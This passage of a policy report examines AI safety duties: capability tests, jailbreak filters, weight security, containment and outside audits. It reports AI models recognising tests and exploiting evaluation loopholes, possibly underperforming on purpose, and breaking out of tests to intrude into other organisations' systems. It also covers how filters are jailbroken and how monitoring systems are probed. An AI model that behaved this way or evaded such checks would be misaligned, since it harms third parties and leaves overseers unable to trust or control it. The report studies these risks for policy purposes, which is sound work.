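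The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

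On balance the restriction seems justified. A seven-month jump in exploit writing is large, and Epoch AI expects that wide access would have forced everyone to patch software much faster. The main benefit was extra time, because Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June. Since October it has also offered its most capable models with fewer blocks to vetted security professionals. It is not known how many attacks the delay prevented.

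### What trials with novices found

Biology offers the best evidence on whether high test scores mean real danger. In the largest laboratory study, the Active Site trial, novices with language models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were given goals, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

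The models seem to have helped with the earlier stages. In the group that had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. It also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

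The effect was far larger in tests done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice directing them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

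The two results are compatible because a novice with a model can answer a hard virology question and still contaminate the cells. The answers may be more useful to someone who already has laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and found none, but few of their participants had much experience.

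### Ruling danger out and showing that it is present

These trials show why developers so often can't say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every estimate of uplift comes with a range of plausible values, and if that range includes the level that counts as dangerous, the trial can neither rule out danger nor show it.

If a developer treats a doubling of a novice's chance of success as dangerous, the Active Site trial neither shows nor rules out danger. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut novices' chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

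Developers can easily take too much reassurance from a test that finds no significant difference. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download. In a small trial, the company compared novices' planning with Beam and with an existing model, and found no statistically significant difference. It used this result as one input in judging how much risk Beam would add. That is reasonable, but a small trial will usually miss a moderate effect, and a company can't recall weights once people have copied them.

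Anthropic calls the space between the two standards of proof a "zone of ambiguity." Even the Active Site trial, a large laboratory study that Anthropic supported, left the question open. A larger study would reduce the uncertainty, but the Active Site results appeared six months after the trial ended, and developers can't wait that long for every model.

How a developer responds to an unclear test result depends on whether its policy requires evidence of danger or evidence of safety. Anthropic's policy required evidence of safety, so uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough to require stronger safeguards. If the policy had required them only once danger was shown, the model could have been released under ASL-2.

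That rule is easiest to accept when the safeguard is cheap. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the harm that the safeguard would prevent if it is, and K the cost of the safeguard. The precaution is worthwhile when

**q × L > K**

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of $1 billion. A filter that costs $10 million is worth having if the probability of that loss is above 1%, while a pause that costs $500 million is worth having only if the probability is above 50%. These figures are invented, but they help explain why unclear test results have led to filters and delays of a few weeks, and so far not to a long pause. A company may also require too high a probability before it acts, because it pays for the precaution itself while other people would suffer most of the loss, which is one of the better arguments for having a law.

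### Objections to the tests

Tests become less useful as models improve. Once a model saturates a test, scoring about as high as the test allows, the results can no longer provide reassurance or distinguish one model from the next. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable performance. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.574, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic had already stopped reporting biology tests that an earlier model had saturated.

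New tests can fix part of this problem. Epoch AI could distinguish Mythos from GPT-5.5 only because researchers had since built harder exploit benchmarks. For biology, Anthropic now relies more on experts who spend hours probing the model. More than a dozen took part for Mythos, and the median expert rated its help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saved meaningful time. Such ratings are harder to saturate but more subjective. Anthropic concedes that its judgments depend increasingly on opinion, and that late in testing it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

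According to Bengio and colleagues, dangerous abilities could also go undetected before release because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal when this happens, since that reasoning may not be reliable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

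This objection casts much more doubt on low scores than on high ones. A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability, but it can't fake a working exploit for a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic's findings about Mythos would therefore hold even if the model had detected the test. Testers can check a low score by removing the model's safeguards, testing several versions from different stages of training, and looking for a sudden drop in scores. None of these checks would conclusively expose a model that consistently underperforms.

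A proxy may also leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The biology trials left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could stop many attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed a simulated takeover of a company network in three out of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

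Proxies can also understate what a model can do. The same test capped the computing power for each attempt, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap. More realistic tests are possible but take a lot of work. Participants in the Active Site trial spent a total of about 23,000 hours in the laboratory, and the trial still left out much of what an attacker would have to do.

Testing also creates hazards. Evaluators have to run models without safeguards, give them tools and sometimes encourage them to attack systems. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. A biology trial could teach dangerous skills to the wrong person, and a published result could show an attacker which model to use. Active Site reduced these risks by having participants make a virus that laboratories use to deliver genes, and by asking biosecurity and national security experts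 to approve publication. The obvious precaution for cyber tests is to isolate them from the internet. These hazards are a good reason to limit who runs the most dangerous tests, but a developer that skipped the tests would release the same model knowing less about it.

### Which tests are worth requiring

A test helps with a release decision only if some plausible result would change it. The $10 million filter, for example, is worth having if q exceeds 1%. If the developer thinks q is about 30%, and a new test could only move that estimate to somewhere between 10% and 60%, the developer will keep the filter on whatever the result, and could skip the test without making that decision any worse.

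Anthropic's practice reflects this. When it already has the safeguards a threshold requires, it may analyze in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. Anthropic also says that the biology tests it dropped from the Mythos system card had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments. Developers had still been running those tests and publishing the results.

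| Model | What the tests found | Was there a rule for this result? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Danger from novices not ruled out | Yes | Stronger safeguards at release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws | Not in the main framework | Access limited to selected organizations |
| Claude Mythos Preview, biology | High scores, but no sign of expert-level help with novel weapons | Yes | Little, since strong safeguards were already standard |
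| Astra | Critical cyber ability not ruled out, later confirmed | Yes | Delay of several weeks and tighter security |
| Grok 4 | Exceeded cyber thresholds in a draft framework | Only in draft | No known restriction; the final framework omitted the thresholds |
| Beam | No significant difference in a small novice trial | The trial was one input | Release went ahead |

The cases suggest that a rule helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Anthropic restricted Mythos though no rule required it, while xAI did not keep to its draft thresholds for Grok 4. A company that takes test results seriously may act on them without a legal rule, so a rule probably adds most at companies that would otherwise ignore a bad result or rewrite the threshold.

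A testing duty therefore reduces risk mainly by linking results to actions. Before testing, a developer should have to state what result would trigger which safeguard, what it will do if the result is unclear, and how hard it will try to draw out the model's abilities. The EU's Code comes closer to this than California's law, but neither sets the result at which a developer must stop. A fixed score in a statute would soon be useless because tests saturate quickly.

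Long tables of benchmark scores have little effect on release decisions, especially when a model has already passed the tests and its safeguards are on. Outsiders can still use them. Epoch AI built much of its cyber index from scores that developers had published in system cards, and used it to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. For such checks, a short list of unsaturated tests, run the same way on every new model, would be more useful than dozens of scores that each company produces under its own conditions.

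## Do required safeguards and security measures work?

A worrying test result makes a model safer only if the safeguard it triggers works. Developers rely on filters that stop a model from helping with an attack, security that protects its weights from theft, and containment that limits what it can reach while the developer tests or uses it. The evidence is strongest for filters. Experts now need hours to get past the filters on the best-defended models, up from minutes in the past.

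### How filters work

Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get around those refusals. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are usually smaller AI models that read the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. An input classifier reads the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates at each step how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the reply off.

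The classifiers learn from a "constitution," a written list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without the usual refusals writes examples of both kinds, and the researchers translate and rephrase these examples to make the training data more varied. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

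In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that got through from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by 23.7%.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the best result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

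The early design did worse in Anthropic's later tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four attacks on it that worked on every target question and took an average of 27 hours to find. The researchers then tried three replacements.

| System | Amount of testing | Attacks that worked on every target question | Computing cost (first system = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
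| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 queries | 1, after 100 hours | 1.5 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty program, but outside it experts found some | About 0.3 |
| The same, with a first check that reads the model's internal activity | Over 1,700 hours | None | About 0.04 |

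The comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Still, the last system flagged only one in 2,000 exchanges in real traffic and cost a small fraction of what the first did. For a narrow subject such as chemical and biological weapons, the usual objection to requiring filters, that they are expensive and annoy customers, is now weak.

### How long filters hold against experts

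Anthropic tested its own product, so results from outsiders deserve more weight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked leading developers' safeguards with the developers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack that made the first model answer a wide range of questions about biological misuse. Finding such an attack on the second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

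AISI has nevertheless found such an attack, known as a universal jailbreak, for every system it has tested. A filter that takes seven hours to break won't stop a skilled and patient attacker, but it may stop a novice, and the biology thresholds are mainly about novices. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the account and ban it.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed five hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models AISI examined. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into building and testing them.

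In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI takes this to mean that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert could spend much less.

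Every weakness that FAR.AI found has a known defense that other developers already use in their products, which is a good argument for a legal minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably keep their filters without one, but a minimum could change a lot at xAI and Google. The Code doesn't set one. It asks for mitigations that are "appropriate" and keep risks acceptable by the signatory's own criteria, wording that the Future of Life Institute compares with company frameworks.

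### What stronger filters cost

Filters are much harder to build for cybersecurity than for weapons because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. On average, the filters sent requests to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions.

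Testers quickly found ways around the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies, who leads AISI's attack testing, as saying that his team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team's method sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. Researchers at Amazon separately got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's report and imposed the export controls that took the model offline.

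Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the Amazon bypass minor. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weaker evidence than the broader tests by AISI and FAR.AI. The episode does show an advantage of running models on the developer's own computers, since the developer can then repair a filter for every user at once.

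Safeguards can also block legitimate work, especially in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous ones from the rest. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that two months later, a more precise classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model instead by about 85%. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A law that punished companies only for the attacks they missed would encourage overly broad filters like the first one, which would hinder medical research.

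### Protecting the weights

Filters don't stop someone who has stolen a model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the filters. The developer also can't get the weights back or fix the stolen copy. For these reasons, the safety policies of all twelve companies examined in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover weight security.

Most discussion of weight security uses five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 report for RAND. They began by asking how much money, skill and time different attackers could bring to a theft. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that they identified 38 distinct attack routes and estimated which groups could use each one.

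| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who refers to it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a modest effort | Google DeepMind, for its lower thresholds |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders | Close to the Code's minimum goal |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Google DeepMind, for its highest thresholds; Anthropic, as a recommendation for the industry |
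| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An industry task force |

The Code requires signatories to protect unreleased weights and the systems that can reach them, guard against insider threats, and check that their security works. Company frameworks are less specific. In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's policy clearly identified the attackers it covered but gave high-level outcomes instead of measurable steps. Google DeepMind referred to RAND's levels without specifying measures, because it expected them to change. In its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it includes SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry.

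*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, estimates that frontier companies are at about SL3, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks by states. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic could close this gap by about early 2028 without pausing development or slowing it about as much as a pause would. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for data centers in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

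The task force and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. The task force's three years end in May 2028, and it aims to give companies an option, which could still mean slowing down if they use it. Karnofsky may be too pessimistic about the engineering, but even after a standard is published, building a working data center that meets it would take much more work. A law requiring SL5 now would therefore amount to a pause.

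Even perfect weight security would not prevent the theft of a company's research ideas. RAND points out in a later report that these are far harder to protect, because a company can keep its weights in one place but its ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A state that learned how a model was trained could build its own version, but that would take time and a great deal of computing power, so protecting the weights would still delay it.

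### Everyday security

Karnofsky also worries that limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems drew attention away from small, dull improvements. Weights are very large files, so such a limit gives staff time to notice a theft. With a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. But the limit does nothing to stop an intruder who only wants to use the model or read internal messages.

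The known breaches mostly support him. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, but ordinary account controls failed, so the group didn't need to steal the weights. In May 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that for about two months an xAI employee had left online a key that let anyone query the company's private models. That November, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken some customers' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier.

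None of these intruders is known to have taken weights. That could mean that weight protection worked, that nobody capable tried, or that a state succeeded and kept quiet. The breaches therefore can't show that protecting weights is a waste, only that it was not enough and that cheaper measures would have prevented real failures. Those measures also overlap with weight protection, since Anthropic's policy lists central control of outside software and updates among the likely precautions against opportunistic theft of weights.

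Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies ordinary organizations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds a hands-on technical check. The government requires certification for some of its contracts.

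The British government reports that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But careful firms are more likely to join the certification scheme, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year for every 100 firms, and careless firms make ten. If all the careful firms joined and none of the careless ones did, certified firms would make 90% fewer claims even if the scheme had no effect.

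Better evidence comes from studying the controls themselves. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the controls would stop attacks over the internet that exploited 200 known flaws on small firms' networks. They fully or partly stopped nearly all of them. This result can't be explained by cautious firms being more likely to join, but the study assumes that firms apply the controls, and it covers attacks with common tools rather than attacks by skilled attackers. A government case study also credits Cyber Essentials Plus with an 80% fall in security incidents at St. James's Place, a wealth manager that required its partner firms to get the certificate. Those firms didn't volunteer, but the case study had no comparison group.

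This evidence suggests that a short, checkable list of requirements does reduce ordinary breaches, though probably by less than 92%. A similar list for frontier developers might cover contractors' accounts, exposed keys and suppliers' access to data. It would not stop an attack by a state, but it would be cheap, and an inspector could check compliance without judging whether a risk is "acceptable."

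### Containing models inside the company

A model can also do damage while its developer is using it internally. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face. The rules in force at the time barely addressed how to prevent this. California required large developers to write about the risks of internal use, but did not require any particular barrier between a test and the internet.

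The Code covered more. Its safety and security measures apply throughout a model's life, including testing, and its security goal covers a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. But that goal protects the developer's weights, and only the general duty to keep risks acceptable covered protecting other companies from the model. The Commission also could not enforce any of this until August 2.

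Company policies left similar gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards against a misaligned model, and xAI relied on safety training and written instructions to the model to address loss of control. Neither of xAI's measures would stop a model that ignored them. In its policy of July 8, 2026, Anthropic mainly promises to report on its monitoring of misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the level of risk they pose. It also commits to an "eyes on everything" goal of logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for problems, but ties this goal to models that can automate research.

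Even AISI, a government body that specializes in testing AI, got containment wrong. It gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. It then resumed most of its work.

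It is too early to say how well these controls hold, but the case for requiring them is strong because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had incidents before they had adequate controls. The chance that an organization would have made the fix without a duty (*c* in the earlier formula) was evidently low before the incidents and is higher after them. A new rule would therefore add most at developers that haven't yet had an incident.

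Isolating a model from the internet also makes a test less realistic, so the results may understate what the model could do for an attacker. A sensible rule would make isolation the default and require live monitoring and a named person's approval for any exception.

### Do open-weight models make safeguards pointless?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker who can do the same harm with an open model doesn't need to spend seven hours compromising a closed one.

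AISI's trends report estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. In a newer comparison of cyber abilities, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek, which make the two models, had a public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute looked in November 2025. The Fable 5 dispute illustrates the problem, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

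A filter on a frontier model mostly delays misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer," during which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. Its value depends on what defenders can do in about six months. Software companies can patch many flaws in that time, and the restricted release of Mythos Preview was meant to let them do so. Governments could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but they are unlikely to have new vaccines ready for everyone. The buffer may therefore help more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, even though the filters against biological misuse are much better.

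Developers might also make open models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. AISI sees early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact, though it is unclear how precisely it works. A user can switch off a filter but would have to teach the model a skill it never learned, which might be possible with the right data.

The objection applies to the other safeguards to different degrees. Stolen weights lose much of their value to an ordinary criminal once an open model catches up, but a state might highly value a six-month lead, especially in a model that can speed up AI research. The objection hardly matters for containment. If a developer's most capable model breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital's network, the harm to the hospital is the same whether or not an open model will have the same abilities by the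 following summer.

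## Do outside checks find what developers miss?

Most of the duties described so far leave developers to judge their own work. Outside checks have repeatedly found flaws that developers missed, and developers fixed several of them quickly. There is much less evidence that these checks have changed a decision to release a model. Experiments in other industries suggest that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, which in AI is usually the company under audit.

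### Four kinds of check

| Check | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can it do, and can people get past its safeguards? | The model, ideally including a version without safeguards |
| Reviewing an argument | Does the developer's evidence support its conclusion about risk? | The unredacted report, the data behind it and staff who will answer questions |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company do what its framework and the law require? | Internal records, logs, staff and controls |
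| Government testing before release | Does the model threaten security or public safety? | The model some weeks before release, plus any secret knowledge of threats the government has |

Testing needs the least access, but it can be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using only API access. The model did so well that METR could not determine an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

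Reviewing the developer's argument can reveal mistakes that no test of the model would. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

Compliance auditors also need broad access, but they answer a narrower question. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, auditors in Illinois will get all the materials they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The federal House draft of June 2026 would also have a licensed auditor judge twice a year whether the framework is adequate.

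### Flaws that outsiders found

The clearest successes come from joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic each described the results in September 2025. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used them to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

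AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in enforcement or further training of the filters. At Anthropic, the two institutes attacked successive prototypes of the classifiers that guard Claude. Anthropic patched several specific weaknesses, and after one attack it restructured part of the safeguard system because a patch would not have been enough.

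In the earlier formula, these tests raised both *d*, the chance of detecting a flaw, and *a*, the chance that someone acts on it. Security staff at both companies had already examined the same systems, so *c*, the chance that the same fix would have been made without the check, was probably well below one. However, the accounts of the fixes come from the companies, and neither shows that every reported flaw is gone. The tests are good evidence for outside testing, but because they were voluntary, they are weaker evidence for forcing it on a company that doesn't want to listen.

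Outsiders have also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (October 2026) reported that a pilot exercise had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this. According to METR's *Updates* page, the exercise took only two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, three weeks. In March, one METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found new weaknesses.

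Preparing for an outside check can reveal problems that a developer has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

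Anthropic might have noticed the missing transcripts eventually, but preparing for METR led it to notice them sooner. This resembles Karnofsky's experience of writing a safety report, except that here we know what the company found.

Outside testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. All four intrusions happened in tests that one outside partner built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the separate incident AISI reported in August also involved an Anthropic model, Mythos 5. A rule that requires more outside tests should therefore hold the testers to the same containment standards as developers.

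### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk more often than anyone else has publicly reviewed a developer's. It has agreed each time that the risk was low, but it has also found serious problems with the evidence.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, whose results may mean less if the model notices it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

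METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported such automation. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. The review exposed a bad argument for a conclusion that was probably right. The main danger is that Anthropic might use the same argument again for a more capable model.

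The most important review appeared on October 20, 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well.

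Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That doubt matters more than their agreement because the models will become more capable, and Anthropic might well report low risk again if it used the same methods on a dangerous model.

Access to the internal report also mattered, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, the review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on that internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

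METR had much better access for its next assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since a large speedup could leave less time to notice and correct dangers.

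Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In its private report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

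Readers of the public report could not have learned how close Anthropic thought it was. The estimate is rough. Most of the METR team thought that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release, and they weren't set up to. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when the reviews of it came out, and the October review came out more than three months after the July date that Anthropic's claim applied to. Outsiders learned more from the reviews, and Anthropic's next report may be better because of them. To affect a release decision, a review would have to finish before the release, or the developer would have to promise in advance how it would respond to an unfavorable review.

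### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

METR agreed with Anthropic, which could mean that the risk was low or that METR was too friendly. Other industries offer better evidence on how auditors' incentives affect what they report.

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by *r*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. Let *s* be the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *F* what that exposure would cost the auditor. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays when

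**s × F > r × V**

Suppose a client is worth $10 million to an auditor, and a harsh report adds a 30% chance of losing it. The expected cost of an honest, harsh report is then $3 million. If nobody rechecks the work, *s* is close to zero and a friendly report costs the auditor almost nothing. If a regulator rechecks one report in five, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million, a false report has an expected cost of $4 million, so the auditor does better by being honest. The regulator could instead choose the auditor, which would bring *r* close to zero. These figures are invented, but an experiment in India tested the idea.

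The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. More than half of the plants that auditors passed were therefore over the limit.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the audit system for a random subset of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team rechecked a random share of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

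Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator had not tightened the limits, so the plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see the real numbers and act on them.

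The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking would achieve alone. It also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. But it is one of the few studies of any safety duty that trace the effects of auditors' incentives through to the harm itself.

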